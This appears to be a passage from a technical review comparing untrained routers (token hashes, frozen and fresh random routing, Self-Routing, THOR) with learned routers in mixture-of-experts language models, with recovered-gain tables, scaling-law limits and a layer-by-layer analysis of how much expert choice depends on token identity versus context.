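If earlier layers can set the scores, the router matrix may be unnecessary. Mohamud and colleagues tested this with Self-Routing, which uses the last eight of the hidden state's 768 coordinates as the scores of the eight experts. The top-2 choice and the weighting of the experts' outputs stay the same. In the derivation, each row of P then has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so PPᵀ is the identity matrix and earlier layers set a score by writing it into the corresponding coordinate.

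Self-Routing scored 27.4 on WikiText and 18.9 on LAMBADA, against 26.7 and 19.3 for the learned router. A variant that used eight randomly chosen coordinates, different in each layer, scored 26.5 and 17.9. Over three seeds, the average validation loss was 2.712 for Self-Routing and 2.711 for the learned router. The method also worked in an image classifier, but neither MoE model beat the dense one there, so that result is weak evidence about routing.

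Mohamud and colleagues compared Self-Routing with a frozen random matrix in another model, which had eight experts per layer and 692 million parameters in total. Over three seeds, the loss was 2.838 for Self-Routing and 2.850 for the frozen matrix, a difference of about four standard deviations. They conjecture that training is easier when every layer uses the same coordinates, because each coordinate then keeps a consistent meaning. However, the variant with different coordinates in each layer did at least as well in the GPT-2 model, which is evidence against this explanation.

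They drew two-dimensional maps of the hidden states, colouring each token by its expert, to check whether the model had learned to store routing information in the chosen coordinates. The colours separated more clearly in maps of the routing coordinates than in maps of other coordinates. This is weak evidence. The largest routing coordinate determines the expert, so the colours would separate somewhat even if training had put nothing useful there. The prediction scores are more convincing, because routing choices that ignored the input did far worse.

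Under Self-Routing, some experts from the middle layers onward handled mostly punctuation and document boundaries, while others handled mostly function words, numbers or the later pieces of split words. Researchers often report such surface patterns for learned routers, but here they arose without any router weights.

Most of these comparisons used no balance loss, which may have favoured the untrained methods. In single runs of the 692-million-parameter model without a balance loss, Self-Routing had a slightly lower loss than the learned router, 2.838 against 2.842. Adding a balance loss lowered the learned router's loss to 2.821 but Self-Routing's only to 2.833. The learned router then led by 0.011, well above the typical variation between seeds of 0.003. A balance loss can affect Self-Routing only by changing the hidden states. Mohamud and colleagues did not report results for a frozen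 random matrix with a balance loss.

### Removing the room to adapt

If frozen routers depend on hidden states adapting to them, they should fall behind when hidden states have little room to adapt. Dikkala, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On the Benefits of Learning to Route in Mixture-of-Experts Models* using T5-Base, which has 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers. They placed experts in three of the layers, with two active per token, and trained the model for 500,000 steps on mC4, a large collection of web text.

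At the normal width of 768, freezing the router made almost no difference, with the two versions predicting 70.34% and 70.27% of tokens correctly. Dikkala and colleagues concluded that the earlier layers were learning to route implicitly. They then reduced the hidden state to 32 dimensions and the inner layer of the feed-forward networks from 2,048 units to 256. In these narrow models, the learned router was clearly and consistently better than the frozen one for several different numbers of experts. The frozen router still beat a dense model with similar computation by a wide margin.

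The derivation predicts this. With eight experts, √(N/d) rises from about 0.1 at width 768 to 0.5 at width 32, where redirecting a token can take a change half as long as the hidden state. At width 32, eight experts also use a quarter of the dimensions, and with more than 32 experts the scores cannot all be set independently. A learned router avoids much of this conflict because it can adjust its matrix to the information already in the hidden state.

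Even the narrow models probably retained some implicit routing, since their earlier layers still trained. Dikkala and colleagues therefore treat the frozen router's accuracy as an upper limit on what a model could reach without learning to route. They also acknowledge that a width of 32 is artificial, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about real models. In most of their synthetic tests, the router worked directly on the input, with no earlier layers to adapt, and learned routers usually did better there too.

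Later papers cite this work for opposite conclusions. Fan and colleagues cite it as agreeing with their finding that frozen and learned routers perform alike, which is true of the full-width model. Mohamud and colleagues cite it as evidence that learned routing gives a meaningful advantage, which is true of the narrow models and synthetic tests.

The scores also have little freedom in Ternovtsii and Bilak's models, which have 1,024 very small experts per layer, 12 of them active per token. The router projects the hidden state into a 64-dimensional space, where every expert also has a position, and picks the experts whose directions are closest to the token's. Because all 1,024 scores depend on the same 64 numbers, earlier layers cannot set them one by one. They can move a token toward any expert, but the other 11 active experts will be that expert's neighbours. Training can move experts that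 work well together closer to each other, but if the positions are frozen, chance determines which experts are neighbours.

Here freezing the random positions raised perplexity to 35.03, compared with an average of 34.22 over three seeds with learned positions, a difference of about three standard deviations. The frozen model also did worse than a dense model with equal computation, which reached 34.49. A learned router without the 64-dimensional bottleneck reached 32.76, and widening the space to 341 dimensions improved the original design to 33.14, which suggests that the narrow space held back even the learned router. The frozen result comes from a single run, though it was better than the 36.04 that Ternovtsii and Bilak got by routing on a token's position in the text.

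### Why similar inputs share an expert

Even before the hidden states adapt, a frozen router tends to send similar inputs to the same expert. With two experts whose rows are p₁ and p₂, the router picks expert 1 when (p₁ − p₂) · h is positive. The boundary between the experts is a randomly oriented plane through the origin, and two hidden states separated by an angle θ fall on opposite sides of it with probability θ/180°. Hidden states 10° apart share an expert about 94% of the time, and those 90° apart share one half the time. With more experts, each pair has a boundary of this kind.

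A family of random functions with this property is called locality-sensitive. *TENNOR* (2026), a paper on trustworthy execution of neural networks, defines it formally by two conditions. Two points closer together than some distance r must get the same value with probability at least p₁, and two points farther apart than a larger distance cr must get the same value with probability at most p₂. The family is useful if p₁ is higher than p₂. One example is winner-take-all hashing, which picks a few coordinates at random and returns the position of the largest. Random-coordinate Self-Routing with one active expert would follow the same rule, except that training can change the coordinates.

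In *A Theoretical View on Sparsely Activated Networks*, Baykal, Dikkala and colleagues (2022) used locality-sensitive hashing to explain why a sparse network can do well with an untrained router. In one version of their model, m random planes divide the inputs into 2ᵐ buckets, according to which side of each plane an input falls on. With three planes, and so eight buckets, two inputs 10° apart have about an 84% chance (0.944³) of sharing a bucket. Two inputs at right angles have a 12.5% chance, the same as if buckets were assigned at random.

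Such buckets are useful when the function to be learned is Lipschitz, meaning that its output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. The output then varies by at most LD within a bucket of diameter D, so an expert that returns one representative value for the whole bucket has an error of at most LD. Keeping the error below ε requires buckets with a diameter of about ε/L.

If the inputs fill a space of k dimensions, the number of buckets needed for an error of ε grows like (1/ε)ᵏ, so halving the error multiplies the number by 2ᵏ. But only one bucket is active for each input, so the computation grows only like log(1/ε). Baykal and colleagues prove that a dense model with a random, untrained first layer also needs a width that grows like (1/ε)ᵏ, and the whole model runs on every input.

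They tested the idea on small networks that learned random polynomials of eight variables. The network with locality-sensitive hashing beat a dense network with equal computation once it had at least 2,048 buckets. A network that chose its active units uniformly at random did worse than the dense one, because neighbouring inputs no longer shared units.

Baykal and colleagues found it puzzling that random token tables work in language models. A likely reason is that tokens recur. "Bank" appears thousands of times in a training text and goes to the same expert each time, so that expert has plenty of examples to learn from even if its other tokens are unrelated to banks. Points drawn from a continuous space almost never recur, so an expert can only learn from neighbouring points.

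The theorem explains why a random projection is better than an arbitrary assignment of hidden states, but it cannot predict a language model's perplexity. Eight experts divide a 768-dimensional space into eight regions, each far larger than the buckets in the proof. It is also unclear whether similar inputs should always share an expert, since perplexity rose when Roller and colleagues assigned clusters of similar tokens to the same expert.

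Locality also makes frozen routers unbalanced. If most hidden states point in nearly the same direction, most of them go to the same expert. *Depth scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick) shows that the balance of a random linear router depends on how diverse the hidden states are, and that the router collapses onto a few experts when the states become alike.

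Suppose there are two experts, and every hidden state is the sum of a shared vector and an individual vector half as long. The shared vector adds the same amount to the score difference for every token. This amount is typically about twice the standard deviation of the individual vectors' contribution, which sends about 98% of the tokens to one expert.

This fits the uneven loads in Mohamud and colleagues' GPT-2 models, where the frozen router's busiest expert took 44.9% of the tokens, about the same share as the learned router's busiest expert. Under Self-Routing, the busiest expert took 37.7%. For all three methods, the first two layers sent nearly all tokens to two experts, perhaps because the hidden states were still too similar. A frozen router therefore cannot serve as a balanced baseline, and its good perplexity does not come from even loads.

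### Interchangeable experts

Fresh random routing lacks this consistency, so over many steps all the experts train on the same mixture of text. The loss pushes them all toward the same general-purpose function, and they differ only because of their starting weights and the random assignment of tokens. Extra experts then add parameters without becoming specialized.

Fresh random routing also has two disadvantages that a dense model avoids, and they probably explain why it did worse than the dense models. With two of eight experts active, each expert trains on only a quarter of the tokens. Later layers also receive outputs from a different pair of experts each time, which they have to be able to process.

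Fan and colleagues' sequence-level runs support this account. If the experts are interchangeable, sending the tokens of a sequence to different experts should bring no benefit. With fresh random choices, routing single tokens instead of whole sequences made almost no difference to perplexity on the Wikipedia data (11.752 for tokens, 11.685 for sequences). With the learned router, it lowered perplexity from 10.666 to 9.907.

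*Taming Sparsely Activated Transformer with Stochastic Experts* made fresh random choice work by training the experts to be interchangeable. Its method, THOR, picks two random experts in each layer at every training step. The whole batch passes through the network twice, once with the first expert of each pair and once with the second, which gives two sets of predicted probabilities, q₁ and q₂, for the correct output y. The training loss is

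CE(q₁; y) + CE(q₂; y) + (α/2) [KL(q₁ ‖ q₂) + KL(q₂ ‖ q₁)].

CE is the usual prediction loss. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. The last term penalizes the two experts in each pair for leading to different predictions, and α sets the strength of the penalty. After training, the model picks an expert at random in each layer.

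The paper tested THOR on machine translation and measured quality by BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation (higher is better). On Czech to English, THOR scored 22.4. Without the consistency term it scored 20.8, about the same as a Switch model with a learned router (20.6) and a dense model (20.4). In multilingual translation, a THOR model with 300 million parameters scored 24.4, as high as a Switch model with 5.5 billion parameters and two points above one of its own size.

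Fresh random choices did no worse than the dense model here, even without the consistency term. The low-resource models had only two experts per layer, so each expert trained on a large share of the data. The datasets were also small, and large dense models overfit on small datasets. In a German–English test, widening the dense model's feed-forward networks made its translations worse, while adding experts to THOR kept improving its translations. THOR's advantage over Switch was also largest for languages with little training data. It was 6.7 points on Hindi to English, with 264,000 sentence pairs, but only 0.9 on Czech to English in the multilingual test, with 10 million.

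THOR's benefit therefore looks more like regularization, which guards against overfitting, than like the extra capacity that experts normally provide. The paper compares the method to dropout, which switches off random units during training. But ordinary regularization does not explain the whole gain. On Czech to English, a dense model trained with SMART, a regularizer that needs similar training compute, scored 21.4, a point below THOR. The paper suggests that the experts settle on different solutions and learn from one another.

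Once THOR is trained, it hardly matters which expert processes an input. THOR scored 22.4 whether it picked a random expert for each sentence or for each token, and averaging all the experts raised the score only to 22.6. Replacing the Switch model's trained router with random choice lowered its score from 20.6 to 20.4, so its experts were nearly interchangeable even without a consistency loss.

THOR's experts have different weights, but they do not receive distinct kinds of input, and a consistency loss discourages them from responding differently to the same input. Chen and colleagues object that such a loss makes experts redundant and sacrifices capacity. That lost capacity matters for large language models, which use experts to hold more than a dense model of equal computation can. For translation with little data, a model whose experts had no specialization still outperformed one with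 a learned router.

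## How large the gap is against a dense model, and how it changes with scale

A fixed router may score close to a learned one because it provides most of the benefit of having experts, or because the learned router provides so little benefit that almost any router would come close. Distinguishing these cases requires a comparison with a dense model that does the same amount of computation per token.

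Ternovtsii and Bilak's models have 1,024 very small experts per layer. The best learned router of their main design reached a perplexity of 33.93, and a version with frozen random expert positions reached 35.03, only 3% higher. A dense model with equal computation reached 34.49, which is 0.56 above the learned router and 0.54 below the frozen one. This 3% increase was therefore enough to cancel the whole benefit of having experts.

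### Recovered gain

Recovered gain expresses this comparison as one number. If D, L and F are the perplexities of the dense model, the model with a learned router and the model with a fixed router, then

recovered gain = (D − F) / (D − L).

The recovered gain is fixed routing's improvement over the dense model divided by learned routing's improvement over it. At 100%, the fixed router matches the learned one. At 0%, it does no better than the dense model, and a negative value means it does worse. For example, Roller and colleagues' dense model scored 24.90 on Reddit. With 64 experts in one layer, Switch scored 23.65 and token hash scored 23.16, so the recovered gain is 1.74/1.25, or 139%.

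A dense model has equal compute if its feed-forward network is as wide as a token's active experts combined.

| Source | Data and experts | Untrained router | Gain of learned router | Gain of untrained router | Recovered gain | Equal compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roller and colleagues | Reddit, one layer of 16 | Token hash | 0.90 | 0.89 | 99% | Yes |
| Roller and colleagues | Reddit, one layer of 32 | Token hash | 1.11 | 1.32 | 119% | Yes |
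| Roller and colleagues | Reddit, one layer of 64 | Token hash | 1.25 | 1.74 | 139% | Yes |
| Roller and colleagues | Reddit, one layer of 128 | Token hash | 1.38 | 2.01 | 146% | Yes |
| Roller and colleagues | Reddit, five layers of 16 | Token hash | 1.90 | 1.69 | 89% | Yes |
| Roller and colleagues | Large English corpus, one layer of 64 | Token hash | 1.44 | 1.86 | 129% | Yes |
| Roller and colleagues | Wikitext-103, small dictionary, one layer of 16 | Token hash | 0.91 | 1.00 | 110% | Yes |
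| Roller and colleagues | Wikitext-103, large dictionary, one layer of 16 | Token hash | 1.33 | 0.77 | 58% | Yes |
| Fan and colleagues | Wikipedia, four per layer | Frozen random | 0.924 | 1.021 | 110% | Yes |
| Fan and colleagues | Wikipedia, four per layer | Fresh random | 0.924 | −0.921 | −100% | Yes |
| Fan and colleagues | OpenWebText, four per layer | Frozen random | 1.755 | 1.700 | 97% | Yes |
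| Fan and colleagues | OpenWebText, four per layer | Fresh random | 1.755 | −2.492 | −142% | Yes |
| Mohamud and colleagues | WikiText, eight per layer | Frozen random | 6.9 | 6.6 | 96% | No |
| Mohamud and colleagues | WikiText, eight per layer | Fresh random | 6.9 | −1.0 | −14% | No |
| Ternovtsii and Bilak | WikiText-103, 1,024 per layer | Frozen random | 1.73 | −0.54 | −31% | Yes |
| Ternovtsii and Bilak | WikiText-103, 1,024 per layer | Position in the text | 1.73 | −1.55 | −90% | Yes |

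Gains are reductions in perplexity relative to the dense model. The learned router in the last two rows is an ordinary linear router, which reached a perplexity of 32.76.

In models with ordinary-sized experts, token hashes and frozen routers usually recover about 90% or more of learned routing's gain over a dense model. The exception is the large dictionary, where the hash recovers 58%. In the two equal-compute comparisons, fresh random routing is worse than the dense model by at least about as much as learned routing is better.

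Small differences between these percentages mean little, because nearly all the scores come from single runs. If the learned router's gain is 1.25, an error of 0.1 in the fixed router's perplexity changes the recovered share by 8 percentage points. In Mohamud and colleagues' results, one standard deviation across the learned router's seeds corresponds to about 10 points.

Using the average loss instead of its exponential, the perplexity, would change the positive values in the table by at most two points. The negative values would change by up to 12 points, but none would change sign.

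### How the choice of baseline changes the result

Fan and colleagues trained dense models of three widths, so the same two routers can be scored against each. These are the results on OpenWebText:

| Dense feed-forward network | Dense perplexity | Gain of learned router | Frozen random | Fresh random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As wide as one expert (less compute) | 26.195 | 3.563 | 98% | −19% |
| As wide as two experts (equal compute) | 24.387 | 1.755 | 97% | −142% |
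| As wide as four experts (equal parameters) | 22.700 | 0.068 | 19% | about −6,100% |

The frozen router's result is nearly the same for the first two dense models because F is close to L. This makes the numerator and denominator nearly equal, so changing D hardly affects the ratio. Fresh random routing is far from the learned router, so its result depends heavily on which dense model is used.

In the last row, where the learned router has almost no advantage, the two routers still differ by only 0.055, but that is most of the 0.068 gap between the learned router and the dense model. The equal-parameter dense model does much more computation per token than the MoE models. It is the relevant comparison if memory is scarce, but not if the aim is to have more parameters at the same speed.

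This helps adjust for the unequal compute in Mohamud and colleagues' comparison, where the dense model is only as wide as one expert. In Fan and colleagues' models, doubling the dense width accounted for about half of the learned router's advantage over the narrow dense model on both datasets. If the same were true of Mohamud and colleagues' models, an equal-compute dense model would score about 30 instead of 33.6. The frozen router's recovered gain would then fall only from 96% to about 91%, but the recovered gain of fresh random routing would fall from −14% to about −130%, close to the OpenWebText result in the table above.

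A poor learned router can inflate recovered gain. In the 64-expert Reddit models, Switch without a balance loss beat the dense model by only 0.10, which would give the token hash a recovered gain of 1,740%. The figure is 183% with a weak balance loss and 139% with the best setting. In the models with five expert layers, tuning the balance loss lowered the hash's recovered gain from 99% to 89%.

Even a well-tuned Switch may be a weak baseline. Clark and colleagues found that adding a Sinkhorn step to the same kind of router, to spread tokens more evenly, improved performance and made the balance setting matter less. In the smaller models of Dai and colleagues, the comparison also depended on the learned router. The hash achieved 114% of BASE's gain and 105% of Switch's, but only 91% of that of *StableMoE*, whose router stops changing early in training. The values above 100% therefore show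 that a hash can beat particular learned routers, but they don't show that learning is useless.

The ratio is meaningless when the learned router does worse than the dense model. When Fan and colleagues routed whole sequences on OpenWebText, the dense model scored 24.387, the frozen router 24.590 and the learned router 24.980 (lower is better). Both routers did worse than the dense model, and the frozen router did better than the learned one, yet the formula gives 34%, as if the frozen router had achieved a third of the learned router's improvement.

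Two routers can perform similarly because both do badly, as a related experiment in sparse attention shows. *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a model with 31 million parameters in which gates weaken the connections between tokens. Perplexity was 48.73 with learned gates and 49.83 with frozen random gates, a difference of about 2%, but it was 37.32 without gates. Learning the gates closed only about 9% of the gap between random gates and no gates.

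Training the same kind of gate on a finished network with fixed attention weights lowered perplexity from 46.86 to 37.33 in 500 steps, so the gates were capable of more than they learned in joint training. They probably had little to learn there because the rest of the network adapts to whatever gates it has. The parallel with experts is limited, since gates restrict what a dense model can already do, while experts add parameters to it.

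### A thousand small experts

Ternovtsii and Bilak ran the main test so far of untrained routers with many small experts. Their models have eight layers and 76 to 84 million parameters, and were trained on 1.64 billion tokens, about 14 passes over WikiText-103. Each expert has one hidden unit and 12 experts are active per token, so the dense model with equal compute has only 12 hidden units in its feed-forward network.

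| Model | Perplexity | Difference from equal-compute dense |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, equal parameters | 29.36 | −5.13 |
| Learned linear router | 32.76 | −1.73 |
| Best learned cosine router | 33.93 | −0.56 |
| Dense, equal compute | 34.49 | 0 |
| Frozen random positions | 35.03 | +0.54 |
| Position in the text | 36.04 | +1.55 |

The frozen router's closest learned counterpart is the best of the cosine routers, which pick experts by direction and share its 64-dimensional design. The frozen router's recovered gain is −96% against that router and −31% against the linear router. Both figures are imprecise because the differences they are calculated from are small.

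The frozen router may not actually be worse than the dense model, since each score comes from a single run. If both scores vary between seeds as much as the main cosine design's, which has a standard deviation of 0.25, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.35. The frozen router's deficit of 0.54 is only about 1.5 times that. The deficit of routing by position, 1.55, is more than four times as large as that standard deviation and much harder to attribute to chance.

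The result for position is also weak evidence about token hashing, which did far better than routing by position in the Reddit models. Ternovtsii and Bilak did not test token hashing, so their results don't show whether a lookup table still works with a thousand experts.

Their setting also gave any router little room to help. They acknowledge that nobody would deploy a dense model with such a narrow feed-forward network. Their best router improved on that model by only 5%, while the equal-parameter dense model, with about 93 times as much feed-forward computation, did far better than every MoE model. The trained network did rely on its experts, since switching them off raised perplexity from 33.9 to 494.5, but a network trained from the start with 12 ordinary units performed almost as well as the one with its experts on.

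The partial repeat of the study on OpenWebText used only learned routers, so the poor results of the untrained routers come from one small model design and one dataset. These results still show that frozen routing can fail to beat a dense model, which did not happen in the models with a few large experts.

### How the gap changes with model size

Clark and colleagues ran the largest controlled comparison of a token hash with learned routers. They trained 168 models on the same 130 billion tokens. Six were dense models with about 15 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The rest were routed versions of those six, with nine different numbers of experts, from 2 to 512, for each of three routing methods. The largest routed models have about 200 billion parameters in total.

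Each token uses one expert in every other feed-forward layer, so a routed model does about as much computation per token as the dense model it came from. The routing methods are a token hash, Sinkhorn-BASE, and a router trained by reinforcement learning. In the last method, choosing an expert is an action, and the reward is the probability the model gives the correct next token.

All three methods beat the dense models at every size. Sinkhorn-BASE had the lowest loss throughout, although the reinforcement-learning router came close in small models. Hash routing generally came last. Chance is unlikely to explain a consistent ranking, and repeating some 130-million-parameter runs with three seeds changed the loss by at most about 0.01.

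On Reddit, by contrast, hashing usually beat Switch. One reason is that most of the Reddit models had only one expert layer, which favours hashing.

They summarize the results with a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss L from the size of the model. In its simpler form, it is

log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d,

where N is the number of parameters that process each token, E is the number of experts, and logarithms are to base 10. A dense model has E = 1, so log E is zero and only the usual dependence on model size remains. The terms with log E combine to

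(b + c log N) log E.

The expression in brackets is the slope, which determines how much adding experts reduces the loss. At a slope of −0.031, doubling the number of experts multiplies the loss by 2^−0.031, or 0.979, a reduction of about 2.1%. At −0.015, the reduction is only about 1%.

The interaction term c determines how this benefit depends on model size. If c were zero, doubling the number of experts would reduce the loss by the same percentage at every model size. For all three methods, c is positive and b is negative, so the slope moves toward zero as N grows, and adding experts helps less. The full version of the law also replaces E with a quantity that levels off at several hundred experts.

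Clark and colleagues also fitted the slope separately for five of their model sizes. The last column shows the slope for hash routing divided by the slope for Sinkhorn-BASE.

| Parameters per token | Slope, Sinkhorn-BASE | Slope, token hash | Hash relative to learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million | −0.035 | −0.031 | 89% |
| 25 million | −0.031 | −0.029 | 94% |
| 130 million | −0.029 | −0.025 | 86% |
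| 370 million | −0.024 | −0.021 | 88% |
| 1.3 billion | −0.019 | −0.015 | 79% |

The ratio roughly corresponds to recovered gain. It compares how much each method benefits from adding experts, but leaves out any advantage or disadvantage a method has with very few experts. The hash gets most of the learned router's benefit at every model size. Its share shows no clear trend up to 370 million parameters and is lowest at 1.3 billion, where rounding alone means it could be anywhere from 74% to 84%. This suggests that learned routing may matter more in larger models, but the evidence depends heavily on one model size.

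### The predicted limits of routing

If the slope keeps moving toward zero, extra experts eventually stop helping. Setting b + c log N to zero gives the model size at which this happens:

N = 10^(−b/c).

Clark and colleagues calculate that routing stops improving on a dense model at 937 billion parameters per token for Sinkhorn-BASE, 85 billion for reinforcement learning and 83 billion for hashing. If these estimates are right, learned routing with Sinkhorn-BASE would remain useful in models up to 11 times as large as the largest that hashing could improve.

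These limits are far outside the data. The largest models in the fit use 1.3 billion parameters per token, and the limit is about 64 times that size for hashing and about 720 times for Sinkhorn-BASE. The formula also puts the ratio b/c in an exponent, so small errors in b or c can change the limit a lot. According to the paper, changing b by 0.01 could move the limit for reinforcement learning from 85 billion to 9 billion.

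The limit is very sensitive to rounding in the published coefficients. For hashing, the printed values of b = −0.136 and c = 0.012 give a limit of 215 billion instead of 83 billion. Unrounded values that round to these coefficients give limits from about 69 billion to 740 billion.

The printed coefficients are also rounded too heavily for calculating the difference in loss between two methods. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters per token and 64 experts, the rounding of c alone can change the predicted loss by 1.9%. The slopes in the table imply a difference of only about 1.7% between hashing and Sinkhorn-BASE for this model, so the rounding error could hide or reverse it.

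As a cruder check on the limits, a straight line through the five slopes, plotted against log N, reaches zero at about 440 billion parameters for Sinkhorn-BASE and 120 billion for hashing. Sinkhorn-BASE still has the higher limit, but the ratio is less than 4 instead of 11. The evidence that learned routing has a higher limit is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the value of either limit.

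Clark and colleagues tested the extrapolation once, with a model that used about 7 billion parameters per token and had 64 experts. It still clearly beat a dense model of the same size. But they trained its router with reinforcement learning and used different training settings than for the other models, so the result is not direct evidence about hashing.

Hashing's advantage over the dense model grew slightly with more training data. The researchers trained some of their smallest hash models four times as long as usual, on about half a trillion tokens. The longer training lowered the dense model's loss by 0.05 and that of a hash model with 512 experts by 0.07. The researchers expect the limits to rise with more data as well. The slopes also depended on how far a run had got through its learning-rate schedule, so even models trained on the same number of tokens could give different predictions.

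The benefit also depends on the test data. For a routed model with 110 million parameters per token and 32 experts, the law predicts the same validation loss as a dense model with 370 million parameters. The equivalent dense model has 284 million parameters on LAMBADA and 535 million on the Pile, a varied collection of text. Across these tests, Sinkhorn-BASE tended to scale best for large models with many experts, but whether hashing or reinforcement learning scaled better varied.

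### Evidence from larger and newer models

Later experiments have been much smaller or lacked a full set of baselines. Mohamud and colleagues compared a learned router with Self-Routing, which reads expert scores directly from the hidden state, in models of up to 2 billion total parameters.

| Total parameters | Experts per layer | Loss, learned router | Loss, Self-Routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 373 million | 4 | 2.872 | 2.874 |
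| 692 million | 8 | 2.842 | 2.838 |
| 2.01 billion | 8 | 2.782 | 2.785 |

The difference in loss between the routers changes sign and does not grow with size. Recovered gain can't be calculated because there is no dense model here, but the difference can be compared with the effect of doubling the number of experts. Going from four to eight experts lowered the learned router's loss by 0.030, while the routers differ from each other by at most 0.004.

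However, these runs used no balance loss. With a balance loss, the learned router led by 0.011 in the 692-million-parameter model, which is more than a third of the benefit of doubling the number of experts. When each expert instead picked its highest-scoring tokens, the lead was 0.017, more than half of that benefit.

Commercial models provide only indirect evidence. *DeepSeek-V4* uses token hashing in the first three expert layers of both its models, which have 43 and 61 layers, and learned routing in the rest. The models have 256 and 384 routed experts per layer, with six active for each token. They show that a very large model can be strong with hashing in a few early layers, but DeepSeek-AI reports no comparison with a version that learns to route in those layers. It trained the larger model on 33 trillion tokens, about 250 times as many as Clark and colleagues used, so their fitted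 limits cannot replace that comparison.

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to compare a token hash, a learned router and an equal-compute dense model trained under the same conditions at anything near this scale, although one may exist. Recent scaling studies of MoE models don't fill this gap because, as Ternovtsii and Bilak point out, they vary the amount of data and the number and size of the experts but treat the routing method as fixed.

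The same two authors see reasons to expect either outcome in larger models. According to their summary of the sparse-attention work, learned and frozen gates tied exactly at 1.7 billion parameters, which suggests that a large network can adapt to almost any router. But they note that hashing falls further behind as the number of experts grows. Clark and colleagues warned in 2022 that results at a single size cannot be extrapolated, and asked for new routing methods to be tested at several model sizes and expert counts. Untrained routers have largely not been tested this way in models with hundreds of small experts.

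## How far a learned router behaves like a token lookup table

A token hash may perform nearly as well as a learned router because the learned router already picks experts mainly by the token's identity. A fixed table would then lose only what context adds to the choice. Two earlier results suggest this. Lewis and colleagues could often predict the expert from the token alone, and *StableMoE* did well after replacing its learned router with one trained to imitate it without using context. Neither result shows how much a learned router's choice for the same token varies with context.

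### Comparing sets of experts

With top-k routing, every token gets a set of k experts at each layer. Researchers usually compare two such sets, A and B, by their Jaccard overlap, the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose a layer has 16 experts, four of them active per token, and the router makes these choices:

| Token | Passage | Experts |
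|---|---|---|
| "bank" | About rivers | 2, 5, 9, 14 |
| "bank" | About loans | 2, 5, 9, 11 |
| "loan" | About loans | 3, 5, 11, 16 |

The two occurrences of "bank" share three of five distinct experts, so J = 0.6. In the passage about loans, "bank" and "loan" share two of six, so J = 0.33. The "bank" by the river and "loan" share one of seven, so J = 0.14. This last overlap is about what chance would give, since two random sets of four experts out of 16 share one on average.

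Under a token hash, two occurrences of the same token always have an overlap of 1. If the table is random, different tokens overlap only by chance, even in the same passage. The router in the example falls between a table and a purely contextual rule. Token identity affects the overlap more than context does, but the passage about loans still increases the overlap between "bank" and "loan".

The chance level also depends on how evenly the router uses its experts. If it picks expert i for a fraction fᵢ of all tokens, two unrelated tokens share Σfᵢ² experts on average. This sum is smallest when all experts are equally popular. A few very popular experts therefore increase the average number of experts that two tokens share, even when the tokens and their contexts are unrelated.

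### OpenMoE's claim and the layer-by-layer evidence

The claim that learned routers choose experts mainly by token and largely ignore context is associated with *OpenMoE* (2024), in which Xue, Zheng and colleagues described a family of open MoE models. They based this conclusion on counts of how often each vocabulary item went to each expert over a whole dataset.

Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, object that this analysis covered a single layer and did not check whether a token kept the same experts when its context changed. Each token's totals can hide such changes. If "bank" goes to expert 3 in 60% of its occurrences and to expert 9 in the rest, the totals are the same whether the split is random or depends on whether "bank" means a riverbank or a lender. Totals can rule out a large effect of context only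 when a token almost always goes to the same experts.

Hayashi and colleagues measured the overlap directly in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 40 layers and 256 routed experts per layer, eight of them active for each token. They gave it one prompt, for a C function that sorts a million integers. Their search branched into several candidates wherever the model was uncertain about the next token. They analysed 851 complete programs.

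The programs differed in comments and blank lines, so the same position in two programs could hold unrelated code. The researchers therefore grouped programs that compiled to identical assembly code and aligned their token sequences. They then calculated the overlap separately for positions with the same token and positions with different tokens.

| Layer | Same token, equivalent programs | Same token, other programs | Different tokens, equivalent programs | Different tokens, other programs |
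|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.828 | 0.709 | 0.087 | 0.101 |
| 4 | 0.674 | 0.513 | 0.122 | 0.103 |
| 8 | 0.664 | 0.495 | 0.177 | 0.190 |
| 14 | 0.618 | 0.485 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 20 | 0.597 | 0.437 | 0.212 | 0.194 |
| 26 | 0.575 | 0.433 | 0.194 | 0.188 |
| 34 | 0.666 | 0.483 | 0.116 | 0.156 |
| 38 | 0.616 | 0.401 | 0.207 | 0.118 |

Two random sets of eight experts out of 256 have an overlap of about 0.016. An overlap of 0.828 means two sets share about seven of their eight experts, 0.618 means about six, and 0.223 about three.

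Routing is most like a lookup table in the first layer (layer 0), where the same token keeps most of its experts across programs and different tokens share only one or two. Even there it is not exactly a table, because attention runs before the experts and has already added some context to the hidden state. By layer 14, the same token keeps fewer of its experts across programs, and different tokens share more.

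Comparing non-equivalent programs is the better test of whether a router acts like a token lookup table. Equivalent programs give a token almost the same context, so even a router that relied heavily on context would often route it the same way. Between non-equivalent programs, the routing overlap for the same token falls from 0.709 at layer 0 to 0.485 at layer 14 and 0.401 at layer 38.

Token identity continues to affect expert selection throughout the network, although context changes part of the expert set. At every layer in the table, expert overlap is higher for the same token in different programs than for different tokens, and at layer 14 it is still more than twice as high. These results support a weaker claim than Hayashi and colleagues' conclusion that token identity dominates in the first layers and context in the middle ones.

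The effect of context on different tokens is also smaller than it first appears. The reported overlap of 0.223 is 14 times the chance level only if the router uses all experts equally, but at layer 14 it picked one expert for 67% of all tokens. If the other 255 experts were equally popular, two unrelated tokens would share 0.67² + 7.33²/255 = 0.66 experts on average instead of 0.25. This raises the chance level to at least 0.04, so the observed overlap is at most about five times chance. The test used only one prompt, so it can't show whether that expert is popular in all text or only in C code.

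But popular experts probably don't explain all of the overlap between different tokens. Hayashi and colleagues followed 20 pairs of programs that were identical up to a branching point. The overlap between different tokens fell from 0.257 just after the branch to 0.086 after 200 more tokens. If it came only from experts that were popular throughout, it should have stayed about the same. The same-token overlap also fell, from 0.578 to 0.294, although by then the two programs had the same token at only about 2% of positions.

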